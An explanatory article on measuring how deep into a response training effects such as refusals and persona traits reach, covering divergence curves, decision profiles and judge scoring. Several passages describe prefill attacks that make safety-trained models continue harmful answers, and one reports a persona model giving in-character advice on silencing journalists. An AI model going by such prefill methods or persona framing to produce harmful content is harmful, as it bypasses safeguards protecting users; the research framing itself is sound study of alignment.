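# Measuring token depth for character traits that have no single decision point

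## What token depth means for refusals, and why character traits are harder

Token depth measures how far into a language model's response an effect of training reaches. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model produces its response one token at a time. The idea comes from research on safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In 2024 researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind found that this training mostly changed the first few tokens of a model's answers, and they called such training shallow. Developers now also train models to have character traits, such as warmth, curiosity or, in some research models, sarcasm. It is hard even to ask precisely whether character training is shallow in the same sense, because no single token makes an answer warm.

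*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a paper on halting harmful answers midway, defines depth as the number of tokens the assistant has generated since the user's prompt, so depth 0 is the point directly after the prompt. This is unrelated to the number of layers in a neural network, and a network with eighty layers can have safety training that affects only the first three tokens of its answer.

### How a model writes

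A language model takes a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, writes the probability of a whole response as a product of such steps (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method):

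P(response) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

Here y₁ is the first token, y₂ is the second, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The model does not revise tokens it has already generated, so the earlier a token comes, the more of the response it can influence.

The first k tokens of a response are its prefix. When an experimenter writes the prefix and the model has to continue from there, the prefix is called a prefill. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* gives a harmless example. A user asks the model for its favourite colour, and the developer starts the reply by naming green and stopping at the word "because", so the model has to produce a reason for liking green. The model's computation is the same whoever wrote the opening, so an experimenter can use a prefill to put the model into a situation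 it would rarely reach unaided. Anthropic's page describes older models. Claude 4.6 and later versions do not support prefills, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from the software company Agno. Experimenters who need prefills therefore use older models or open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

### Comparing two models at one position

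To find where training has changed a model, researchers compare its next-token probabilities with those of the same model before the training. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that only two tokens could open an answer, "I" and "Sure". The model before training gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, "I" has 0.9 and "Sure" has 0.1. For each token, one multiplies the trained model's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and then adds up the results:

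0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

If training had changed nothing, both ratios would be 1, so both logarithms and the divergence would be 0. If it had raised the probability of "I" to 0.99, the divergence would be 0.637. The order of the two models matters; swapping them in the original example gives 0.511. With a real vocabulary, the sum runs over tens of thousands of tokens.

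Per-token divergence repeats this calculation at every position of a text. Both models read the same fixed text without generating any of their own, a procedure called teacher forcing. The resulting curve shows how much the models' predictions differ at each position, but not what the difference is about. A change in how a model uses commas raises the curve, as does a new willingness to refuse.

### The finding about refusals

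In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) applied these tools to two model families, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each family has a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to be a safe assistant. The researchers tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The paper was one of three to win an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

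The safety-trained models refused in very few ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with either "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the trained Gemma model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". The researchers then started the answers of the base models, which had not been trained to refuse, with similar phrases. This reduced the Llama base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The rate was 14.4% with "I apologize" and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Refusals in ordinary text seldom turn into compliance halfway, and a base model has already learned that pattern. Safety training could therefore get most of its visible effect just by making a refusal opening likely.

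Over a fixed set of harmful answers, the per-token divergence between the trained and base models was far higher in the first few tokens than later on. This suggests that training mainly changed how the models begin their answers. Consistent with this, the trained models refused much less reliably once an answer had already begun to comply.

A falling divergence curve would not establish the point without the other results. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had already found one on 1,000 instructions that were mostly ordinary questions. At 77.7% of positions, the assistant-trained model chose the token that the base model ranked first, and the divergence between the two shrank as the answer went on. A harmless explanation is that both models were run over the assistant-trained model's own answer, which gave the base model more evidence about how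 to continue as it grew longer. Qi and colleagues instead used texts that a safe model ought to break off. If the trained model's predictions nearly match the base model's in the middle of such a text, training has not done enough to make the model stop. Whether the downward slope indicates a defect therefore depends on whose text the models are reading.

Training can also change depth. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to keep it useful. The model then diverged more from the base model at later token positions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a related gain from a newer training method. It measures how much the log-probability of each unsafe token drops, and between positions 20 and 100 the average drop grew from 3.3 to 9.0.

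*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety alignment as shallow, but it introduces a model that assesses a request before deciding how to respond. This model's divergence from an unaligned counterpart is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that carries the decision, and fades afterwards. The peak comes later because the decision does, which fits Young's theoretical argument that training acts on the positions where the outcome is still undecided.

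### Why the refusal case was measurable

This work was possible partly because refusal has a yes-or-no outcome. GPT-4 graded responses from 1 to 5, but the top grade was a natural cutoff for deciding whether the model had complied. Refusals are also easy to recognise from their openings, since nearly all of Llama's begin with one of two short phrases that a text search can find.

Most important, the opening largely determines the rest of the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began. Up to 16.4% of the Llama base model's answers were harmful despite a refusal opening, but the dependence is strong enough to make "how many tokens deep?" a clear question. To answer it, one finds the position by which the outcome is practically fixed and checks whether training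 has changed anything beyond it.

### What character training aims at

Character training is the part of a model's later training that shapes its traits and manner. The term became public with Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), which named curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness among the aims. Developers wrote a list of traits. The model then generated messages a user might send on related subjects, wrote several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the traits. Developers used those rankings to train the model further. Anthropic wanted the traits to nudge the model's general behaviour, not to work as rules without exceptions. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* states that the company also trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically.

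In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert describes the target as the features and behaviours of the language a model uses, and says the subject is largely unexplored in the public literature. In *Open Character Training* (2025), the main open implementation, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues trained three small open-weight models to adopt eleven personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a nonchalant one. They use "depth" to mean how well a persona withstands attempts to break it, not position in a response. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines how reliably a model stays in its default character, and token depth concerns the same question within a single answer.

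Maiya and colleagues asked several versions of Llama 3.1 8B where to buy steroids, and all of them declined. The original model said it could not help, the sarcastic version said the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic version wrote about rivers carving stone. A yes-or-no measure of refusal gives all these versions the same result, so it does not detect the effect of the character training.

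### A refusal and a sarcastic answer side by side

The refusal below, from Qi and colleagues, is a 325-token reply to a request for help with a burglary. The sarcastic answer is from Maiya and colleagues, who asked the model what it most liked to talk about with humans.

| Place in the answer | Refusal | Sarcastic answer |
|---|---|---|
| First two words | "I cannot": the outcome is already visible | "Oh yes": could open a delighted answer or a mocking one |
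| Rest of the first sentence | "fulfill your request": confirms it | "nothing quite like sitting around discussing": overdone enthusiasm, a first sign |
| Soon after | "It's not within my programming": a reason, same outcome | "How delightfully meta!": a further sign |
| Middle | Still a refusal | "an entire industry around anthropomorphizing machines": open mockery |
| End | Still a refusal | "a pressing existential dilemma", about pineapple on pizza |

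In the refusal, the same words both reveal the outcome and determine it. No single phrase does this in the sarcastic answer, because a reader would still call it sarcastic if any one of the quoted phrases were removed. The answer could also turn sincere after its first paragraph without contradicting itself, and then the early signs of sarcasm would accurately describe only the opening.

The first word isn't much help either. The nonchalant persona's published answer about a barking dog begins with "Oh man", and the impulsive persona's answer about differential geometry begins with "Oh!". The original model's replies to the same three prompts don't open this way. An opening "Oh" may therefore be a fair sign that someone has given this model a persona, without reliably indicating which one.

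Other traits can appear even later. Curiosity, for example, might show only when the model asks the user a real question after three paragraphs of plain explanation. Lin and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary assistant training. The words that training changed most were largely stylistic and included "Remember", which tends to introduce closing advice. A smoothly falling average curve can hide such late changes because they occur at a different position in every answer.

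Traits also come in degrees. A judge (a language model or person that scores the text) can rate an answer's warmth from 0 to 100, but no cutoff between warm answers and the rest is as natural as the line between complying with a harmful request and refusing it. If a researcher sets the threshold at 50, the score will cross it at some token in many answers. Raising the threshold to 70 changes the measured depth even though the model is the same.

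Length, topic and changes in the judge are the main sources of false results. A longer prefix gives the judge more places to find a sign of the trait, so the score can rise with length even if the model is no more sarcastic at token 200 than at token 20. The topic of a conversation can shift the character by itself, as in the therapy-like conversations Lambert describes, where the model drifts from its usual Assistant persona turn by turn. A new version of the judge can also move every score at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that such changes shifted essay grades by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

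## Choosing which quantity "depth" refers to

The question of how many tokens deep a model's sarcasm goes can be about the text, how the text became sarcastic, or what training did to the model. The answers can differ for the same model, so a researcher has to choose among four quantities before measuring anything.

| Quantity | Question | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|---|
| Expression profile | Where in the response does the trait show? | Trait scores of successive segments, each judged alone |
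| Decision profile | Which positions settle the final trait score? | The expected final score before and after each token |
| Per-token divergence | Where did training change the next-token probabilities? | Two models' predictions on the same fixed text |
| Recovery curve | How much of the trait survives a contrary opening? | Continuations after out-of-character prefixes of growing length |

With refusals, one number could roughly stand for all four, because so much depends on the opening words.

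Traits lack this overlap. Suppose a model trained to be curious explains bicycle gears at length and ends by asking what the user's own bike is like. The expression profile stays near zero until that last sentence. But if the model opened by promising to come back to the user's bike, the decision may lie much earlier. Training may have only made the promise more likely, since an untrained model that has written such a promise will also tend to keep it. The divergence would then be high at the opening and low at the question. If an experimenter replaces the opening with a curt one, the other three measurements don't show whether the model will still ask the question.

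Some researchers use "depth" in a sense that does not involve token position. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models a persona through a system prompt, examples or further training, and had GPT-4.1 judge their answers to 30 test items. Their "Persona-Adoption Depth" score combines items on whether the model claims to be the persona and keeps up the claim under pressure. A separate score, "Value Drift", mostly tracks movement towards harmful behaviour. Four versions of GPT-4.1 all introduced themselves as Voldemort, but when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made with examples refused and the version made with a system prompt gave advice in character. The method distinguishes claiming to be a persona from behaving like it, but it gives each response a single verdict, so a persona could score as deep even if it faded after the first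 paragraph. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, likewise call a change superficial if it only restyles tokens at the final selection step, wherever in the response that happens.

### How a response settles its final score

Young derived the decision profile for harm, but the derivation works for any bounded score that depends only on the finished text. A trait score T from 0 to 100 qualifies if the judge always gives the same text the same score.

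For a fixed prompt, let h_t be the expected final score after the first t tokens of an answer, meaning the average of T over all the ways the model might continue from there. Before the first token, h_0 is the model's average score on the prompt. After the last token, h_t equals T. Each token raises the expected score, lowers it, or leaves it unchanged.

These moves have no predictable direction. If the likely next tokens led to a higher score on average, h_(t−1) would already include that. So the average move, given the text so far, is zero, and it follows that moves at different positions are uncorrelated. (A sequence with this property is a martingale.) The variances of uncorrelated quantities add up, which gives the result that matters here:

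I_t = the average of (h_t − h_(t−1))²

I_1 + I_2 + … + I_n = the variance of T

Dividing each I_t by the total gives the share of the variance resolved at position t, and these shares form the decision profile. In practice, researchers have to estimate h_t by sampling many continuations.

The profile divides the variance in the score into shares, so the score has to vary. If training has made a model so sarcastic that nearly every answer scores 95, there is very little variance to divide, and inconsistency in the judge may account for much of it. Different prompts also have different profiles. Young offers no rule for combining them, and pooling them carelessly would mix differences between prompts with the effects of decisions made during the writing.

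### A response of ten sentences

A small example shows how much the decision profile can differ from the expression profile. A response has ten sentences, each equally likely to show the trait (scored 100) or not (scored 0), and T is the mean of the ten scores. The table gives three ways the sentences might depend on each other.

| | Sentences are independent | Each repeats the previous mark with probability 0.9 | The first sentence fixes all the others |
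|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark of every sentence | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Variance of T | 250 | 1,357 | 2,500 |
| Share settled by sentence 1 | 10% | 37% | 100% |
| Share settled by sentences 1 to 5 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Average of the other nine after a first sentence without the trait | 50 | 31 | 0 |

The expression profile is the same flat line in every column, so a reader who averaged many responses sentence by sentence could not tell the three models apart.

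The middle column is calculated as follows. If the first sentence shows the trait, the probability that a later sentence also shows it is 0.9 for the second, 0.82 for the third and about 0.57 for the tenth, because the first sentence's influence fades. Averaged over all ten sentences, the expected score rises from 50 to 72.32. If the first sentence lacks the trait, the expected score falls by the same 22.32 points. The square of 22.32 is about 498, which is 37% of the score's total variance of 1,357. The second sentence accounts for another 12%, and the tenth for less than 1%.

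A trait spread evenly over the text can therefore still be decided early. A reader can also make the reverse mistake of treating a strong first sentence in a real answer as decisive. If the model would have written the other nine sentences the same way regardless, the first sentence determines only its own tenth of the score.

The bottom row is a simple form of recovery. Here it follows from the same repeat probability as the decision profile, because the example includes no other mechanism. A real model may treat an opening it would almost never write quite differently from the openings it does write. The decision profile covers only the openings it does write, so recovery needs a separate experiment.

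### What the decision profile predicts about training

Young uses I_t to explain where training acts. Training that rewards the model for a high T and penalises it for moving away from the base model adjusts the model's parameters along a gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the expected score fastest. Young shows that this gradient splits into one contribution per position. The contribution of position t is a covariance, which depends on whether the tokens that a parameter change makes more likely also lead to a higher h_t.

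If the first k tokens determine the score, no later token can change h_t. Its covariance with anything is then zero, so positions after k contribute nothing to the gradient. This is the zero-gradient theorem, and Young calls the smallest such k the horizon. In the right-hand column of the table, nine of the ten sentences lie beyond the horizon, so they would contribute nothing to the gradient even though they contain nine tenths of the trait.

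Most traits have no sharp horizon. If T averages over all the sentences and each retains some freedom, the last one still matters a little. For such cases Young proves a graded version, in which the size of the gradient at position t is at most proportional to the square root of I_t. A further result concerns the trained model's divergence from the base model at position t. Once training has settled, it is at most of the order of

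λ² × I_t

where λ is the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. In the middle column, the tenth sentence settles 0.7% of the variance and the first settles 37%. If the model's probabilities respond equally easily to training at both places, the ceiling on the gradient for the tenth sentence is 13% of that for the first, and the ceiling on the divergence is under 2%.

The divergence result has serious limits for character training. It holds for small λ, when training changes the model only slightly, and may fail for a large change such as a persona that mocks every question. To a first approximation, the I_t in the formula is also that of the model before training, so a profile measured on the finished persona is the wrong one to use.

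The derivation also assumes that every position has its own parameters. A transformer, the usual type of language model, uses the same weights at every position, so a change that makes a sarcastic opening more likely can also alter the probabilities 300 tokens later as a side effect. Young shows in an appendix that late divergence can then be well above zero, but that beyond the horizon it is uncorrelated with the expected score. For refusals, this gives a testable prediction that a trained model may differ from its base model late in a harmful answer without being any more likely to switch to refusing. Young concludes that late divergence is not evidence of deep alignment.

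Finally, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If the other assumptions hold, the divergence should be near zero wherever I_t is. Where I_t is large, the divergence can be large but doesn't have to be, so a researcher can't infer the decision profile from a divergence curve, or the curve from the profile.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides the change in an alignment score among token positions differently, but also gives earlier tokens more weight. Its reason is more mechanical, which is that each token's weight includes the probability of the text before it. That probability is a product of fewer factors near the start, so it tends to be larger there.

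### Persistence as the more basic quantity

Young's argument covers training that rewards finished responses. Developers also train models by imitation (supervised fine-tuning), where the model learns to predict each token of an example answer. Every token counts in the loss, including those at the end, so one might expect the effects to reach further into the response.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* explains why they may not. It defines a base model as autoregressively consistent on a set of texts if, from some position onwards, the model gives each actual next token a probability close to 1. Base models come close to this on program code. In imitation training, the push on the correct token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once a refusal has begun,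 the base model can predict much of the rest, so the first update mainly changes its predictions for the early tokens. Late positions stay predictable, so the next update does the same. The paper proves a version of this for imitation and for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The measurements support a weaker form of the argument. On 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the next token rose sharply over the first positions and then stabilized. But the paper treats values around 0.5 as high for open-ended language. At p = 0.5 the push is still 0.5, so late positions would receive a smaller but not negligible share of the training.

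For traits, this argument can conflict with Young's. A sarcastic answer's tone may be fully settled while its wording is not, because there are many ways to mock a question about pineapple on pizza. Reward-based training would then barely change the later sentences, since the score no longer depends on them, but imitation training would keep changing them, since the model can't yet predict the words. Two models with the same trait and the same expression profile could have very different divergence curves because their developers trained them differently.

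The same paper argues that depth is less basic, and matters less, than how strongly a model tends at any position to continue in whatever way the text is already going. The ten-sentence example supports this. The repeat probability of 0.9 describes the model, and the first sentence's 37% share follows from it. Raising the repeat probability to 0.95 increases that share to 58%. Keeping it at 0.9 but lengthening the response to 100 sentences reduces the share to about 3%, although the model is as persistent as before. Saying that the opening settles 37% of a trait therefore means little without the length of the responses.

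Persistence is harder to summarise for real text, where it probably varies with position, topic and the direction of the change. For example, a model might shift easily from warmth to neutral explanation but rarely return to warmth. A single repeat probability would miss this difference, so position-by-position measurements remain useful even if persistence produces the patterns they measure.

### Newer divergence curves

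The curves Qi and colleagues published in 2024 fell steeply after the first few tokens, but later work on safety produced other shapes. How the researchers made each curve affects what it can establish.

*ShallowDefend* compares a trained model, the same model given instructions to use the assess-then-decide format but no training, and the base model without those instructions. The late peak appears between the first two, a comparison that isolates the training. Both also differ sharply from the base model from the first token on, and stay different throughout. Since the second model had no training, the instructions alone can produce a divergence curve that never falls. A study of character has to give both models the same system prompt, or the curve will partly reflect the prompt.

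The peak comes from having all the models read answers that the base model wrote without the format. The band marking the decision comes from the positions where the models put the decision in their own answers. The text at the peak therefore might not contain a decision, and the peak and the band match only in their position numbers.

The stronger evidence in *ShallowDefend* comes from overwriting the model's decision on 104 final turns of attack conversations and letting it write only the reply. With "refuse" inserted, even the untrained versions replied safely every time. With "comply" inserted, the untrained versions became far less safe, while the trained versions stayed much safer than the untrained ones. Training had thus changed the replies as well as the decisions, although the divergence curve, which was measured on a different set of texts, faded after the decision.

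In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, to examine requests for malicious intent. The curve of divergence from the base model stayed high on safety data and was very low on general data. This rules out a change that affects all text alike, but not a new format that appears only in answers to harmful requests. The training did teach a fixed sequence of assessing, justifying, refusing and redirecting.

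At each position in that study, Sun and colleagues averaged the divergence over only the responses that were at least that long, so short responses drop out at later positions. If the longest responses are also the most altered, the average can stay high even while the divergence falls within every response. Plotting only responses that reach the last position shown would remove this effect. A study of traits should do this routinely, since a chatty persona and a nonchalant one will differ in length.

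The control on general data is also harder to reproduce for character. Safety training should not change how a model answers an algebra question, but a sarcastic persona should be sarcastic about algebra too, so there may be no set of ordinary prompts on which its curve should be flat.

Changing how a model's tokens are picked can raise its divergence curve directly. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found that a safety-trained Llama model's divergence fell from about 1.8 to 0.5 over the response. They then lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured more than the trained model did. With this change, the divergence fell from 10 to 6 instead, and the success rate of attacks with a four-token prefill dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%. But a procedure that pushes away from the base model at every step will produce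 a high curve whether or not it improves safety, so the main evidence of improved safety is the attack results, and the curve adds little.

### Why divergence alone cannot show that a trait changed

Per-token divergence registers every change in the probabilities. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model still favoured more than the trained one were mostly formatting, punctuation and common words. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning, from an experiment that gave a model additional information in a positive and a negative version and listed the tokens whose probabilities changed most under each. Words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Maybe" dominated both lists, which shared 61 of their 69 distinct tokens. A persona's divergence curve could likewise rise at every "Well," and "Oh" without indicating whether the model had become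 warmer or more sarcastic.

A simpler measure counts only the positions where the two models have different most likely tokens, as Lin and colleagues did for ordinary assistant training, but this can miss the trait. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) compares two ways of training a model component to imitate a teacher with a given persona. Both matched the teacher's top token about equally often, but for the impersonal persona, one method produced 0.65 hedging expressions per 100 words and the other 0.51. The difference came from the probabilities of tokens ranked below the top choice, which still affect what a model writes when its output is sampled.

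The curve also depends on the text given to the models, as it did for Lin and colleagues. When the text is one of the sarcastic model's own answers, the base model soon predicts sarcasm too, and the divergence falls. When the text is a plain answer to the same question, the base model keeps predicting plain prose, so the divergence stays up if the sarcastic model still favors sarcastic wording. The weights are the same in both runs, but the first curve would suggest a shallow trait and the second a deep one. Running the models on both texts takes little compute, and comparing the curves is more informative than using either alone.

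Even on a well-chosen text, predictability lowers the curve. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures predictability with the branching factor, the number of equally likely choices per token that would give the same overall variety. For example, a ten-token text with 1,024 effective versions has a branching factor of 2. According to *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026), this factor falls as a response gets longer.

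The base model's probabilities can have a large effect on divergence. Suppose training doubles the odds of a sarcastic word everywhere. Where the base model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.057. Where it gave the word a probability of 0.01, the divergence is 0.004, about a fifteenth as much. If the choices become more one-sided as the text goes on, the divergence curve falls even though training doubled the odds at every position.

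Mathematical training also produces sloping curves, though it involves no refusals or personas. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured how far two models trained by reinforcement learning diverged from the base model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Average divergence was highest near the start, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end. The paper links the divergence at the start to choices of approach, and the divergence at the end to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses varied widely, with high values scattered throughout.

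*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested how well different measures predict which positions fall in the top tenth for divergence, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A token's place in the response and its rank in the base model's predictions scored only 0.53 to 0.57, while measures of the base model's confidence scored up to 0.98. Position can predict poorly even though average divergence slopes with it, because the difference in averages can be small relative to the spread. Together, the slope and the scores suggest that a position's number is often a stand-in for how uncertain the base model was there. A researcher should plot that uncertainty beside the divergence and compare early and late positions where it was similar.

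*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a related correction to individual words. For each token type, it takes the average divergence and subtracts the divergence typical of the positions where that token occurs. A word that stands out only because it tends to open responses then no longer appears important. With a persona, this would help show whether "Oh" stands out because it marks the character or only because it often comes first.

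A directional measure avoids some of these problems. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* uses one such measure, the drop in the probability of unsafe tokens, which at least shows that the model has become less likely to write that unsafe text. For a trait such as sarcasm, one could track the token probabilities of sarcastic and plain answers to the same questions, and see whether the sarcastic answers become more likely relative to the plain ones.

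A second persona can also serve as a control. With the models of Maiya and colleagues, a researcher can compare the sarcastic version with the poetic one as well as with the original. Comparing the two personas largely removes the effect of changes they share, such as the length of the opening or a generally looser style. The remaining divergence is still a distance between probabilities, and there is no fixed way to convert it into points on a sarcasm scale.

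## Scoring responses cut off at increasing lengths

To find where a trait shows, a researcher needs a judge to score the text itself. The researcher cuts off each response at increasing lengths, has the judge score each shortened version, and plots the scores.

The trained model and the original model each answer the same prompts several times. The researcher cuts each response at set lengths, for example every 50 tokens, moving each cut to the nearest sentence end. The researcher should count tokens with one tokenizer for all models, because two models may split the same sentence into tokens differently. In each call, the judge sees the user's question and one piece of text, and scores the trait from 0 to 100. The pieces come in random order, and the judge is not told their positions. The researcher then averages the scores at each cut.

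The plot's meaning depends on which text the judge reads. For a cumulative curve, the judge reads everything up to each cut, such as tokens 1 to 50, then tokens 1 to 100. For the expression profile, it reads only the newest segment, such as tokens 51 to 100. For an expected-score curve, the model writes many new endings from each cut, and the judge scores the finished responses. The average score at each cut estimates h_t, the expected final score on which the decision profile is based.

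The three curves can differ even for one response. Suppose a 200-token answer scores 80 for sarcasm in its first 50 tokens and 40 after that, and the judge's score for a longer text is the average of its parts' scores.

| Text up to token | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | 80 | 60 | 53 | 50 |
| Newest segment alone | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Expected final score, if this model always drops to 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
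| Expected final score, if it drops half the time and otherwise stays at 80 | 65 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The two bottom rows describe different models that could both have written this answer. The final score was predictable throughout the opening for the model that always drops, while the second segment determined it for the other model. Neither the cumulative curve nor the expression profile distinguishes these models.

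### Slopes that appear when the writing has not changed

The cumulative curve in the table is still falling at token 200, although the sarcasm stopped changing at token 50. Averaging turns one sudden drop into a long decline, so a reader of the plot could easily conclude, wrongly, that the persona fades gradually.

A judge that looks for any sign of the trait produces the opposite error. Suppose it gives a yes-or-no score for sarcasm, and each sentence is sarcastic with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n sentences is sarcastic is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% after one sentence, 67% after five and 89% after ten. The curve rises steeply even though every sentence is equally likely to be sarcastic.

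Comparing against the original model doesn't solve this. If each of that model's sentences has a 0.05 probability of showing the trait, the gap between the two models is 15 percentage points after one sentence, 49 after ten and 13 after forty, because by then nearly every text contains at least one sign of the trait. The effect of training seems to grow and then shrink, even though neither model's rate per sentence changes.

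*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a curve with a similar ambiguity. At each turn, a judge scored the whole dialogue so far for unsupported specifics such as invented statistics and citations. For four Qwen models, the score fell by 7.1 to 8.3 percentage points between the first turn and the second, and it had not recovered by the fifth. A cumulative score suits the researchers' question, which was whether early inventions go on affecting reliability. But a false citation from turn 1 is still in the text at turn 5, so the curve would tend to fall even if the model invented things at a constant rate. Scoring each turn alone would show whether the rate had changed.

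Longer texts also give more reliable scores. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between responses, as opposed to accidents of wording or judging. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of k comparable segments together from the reliability r of one:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3, four segments give a reliability of 1.2 / 1.9 = 0.63. Higher reliability doesn't change the average score, but it affects any measure that depends on the spread. If two models truly differ by one standard deviation, the observed difference is about 0.55 standard deviations with one segment (the square root of 0.3) and 0.79 with four. The correlation between the prefix score and the final score rises for the same reason. If a researcher plots either measure against length, the trait will appear to become clearer when only the measurement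 has improved. Differences in raw points avoid this particular problem.

When short responses end, they drop out of the average, which can distort the expression profile as well as a divergence curve. Suppose half the responses score 80 throughout and end at token 150, while the other half score 40 throughout and continue past it. The mean is 60 up to token 150 and 40 after it, though no response's score changed. Real personas could easily produce this pattern. A sarcastic model may answer some questions with a short put-down and others with a long, mostly plain explanation, so the late positions contain only the explanations.

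### Estimating the expected final score

With the expected-score curve, the judge always reads a finished response, so the position of the cut can't change the score by making the text shorter or incomplete. This is a large advantage, but the method requires a lot of sampling, and the sampling noise creates a false curve.

The method of sampling continuations from successive positions comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which tracked how the likely outcome of a text changes from token to token. The outcome is usually the final answer to a question, but it can also be another numerical description of the finished text, such as a trait score.

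In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how noisy such curves are. They had a model reason through multiple-choice questions, then sampled continuations from each position in the reasoning. With 20 continuations per branch, the curve was jagged, and real turning points were hard to tell from chance. With 1,000, it was smooth apart from a few sudden jumps. The noise was almost exactly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many.

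This noise inflates a decision profile because the profile adds up squared steps, so random errors in opposite directions accumulate instead of cancelling out. If the continuations' final scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the researcher samples 20 continuations at each cut, each average has an error variance of 400 / 20 = 20. A step is the difference between two such averages, so noise adds about 40 to every squared step. Over 100 cuts that could add 4,000 to the profile, compared with a real variance of 400 in the final score.

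The noise also isn't spread evenly. As a response nears its end, fewer outcomes remain open, so the continuations vary less and their average becomes more accurate. If v_t is the variance of the final score among continuations from position t, and m is the number of continuations, the expected addition to the squared step at t is

(v_(t−1) + v_t) / m

In the earlier example of ten independent sentences, v starts at 250 and falls by 25 with each sentence, so each sentence accounts for a tenth of the variance. With m = 20, noise adds 23.75 to the first squared step and 1.25 to the last. The uncorrected values are 48.75 and 26.25, so the first sentence seems to matter nearly twice as much as the last. Sampling noise alone can therefore make it look as if the opening decides a trait.

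The simplest remedy is to estimate v at each cut from the continuations and subtract the expected noise. Another uses Young's proof that I_t equals the average fall in v between positions t − 1 and t. The usual sample variance, which divides by m − 1, estimates v without bias, so the difference between successive averages needs no correction. With either method, some positions where little happens will get slightly negative values. The researcher should keep them, since replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias.

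A full measurement requires a lot of text generation and judging. Cutting 100 responses of 300 tokens every 20 tokens gives 15 starting points per response. With 20 continuations from each starting point, the model writes about 4.8 million tokens and the judge scores 30,000 responses. A cumulative curve from the same 100 responses takes 1,500 judgments. Bigelow and colleagues used 1.77 billion tokens for 100 questions and two models, with 200 continuations for each likely next token.

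Spacing the cuts further apart saves money without distorting the total. Because steps at different positions are uncorrelated, the squared step across 20 tokens equals, on average, the sum of the 20 squared single-token steps. The researcher loses only the exact location of a decision, but that can matter. With 30 continuations, Bigelow and colleagues found that widening the spacing from 4 tokens to 16 raised the error near sudden jumps from 0.067 to 0.159, on a scale where 1 means two completely different distributions.

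They also developed a program to smooth the curve, which looks for sudden jumps and pools the results of neighbouring positions between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, smoothing was about as accurate as using 3.3 times as many continuations without it. It was slightly less accurate than the raw data at the largest jumps. The experiments covered only multiple-choice answers, and the method relies on outcomes that stay fairly steady between jumps. A trait score might change a little with every sentence, and pooling could then erase the small changes that the decision profile is supposed to add up.

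For traits, the original responses should be sampled at random in the same way as the continuations, because Young's result applies only if the two match. They sampled the continuations at random but wrote each original response by always taking the most likely token. Matching the sampling also provides a check. For a given prompt, h_t averaged over many sampled responses should be flat, because increases and decreases in individual responses cancel out. If the average slopes, the sampling settings or the judge probably changed along the way.

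### How judges react to longer and cut-off text

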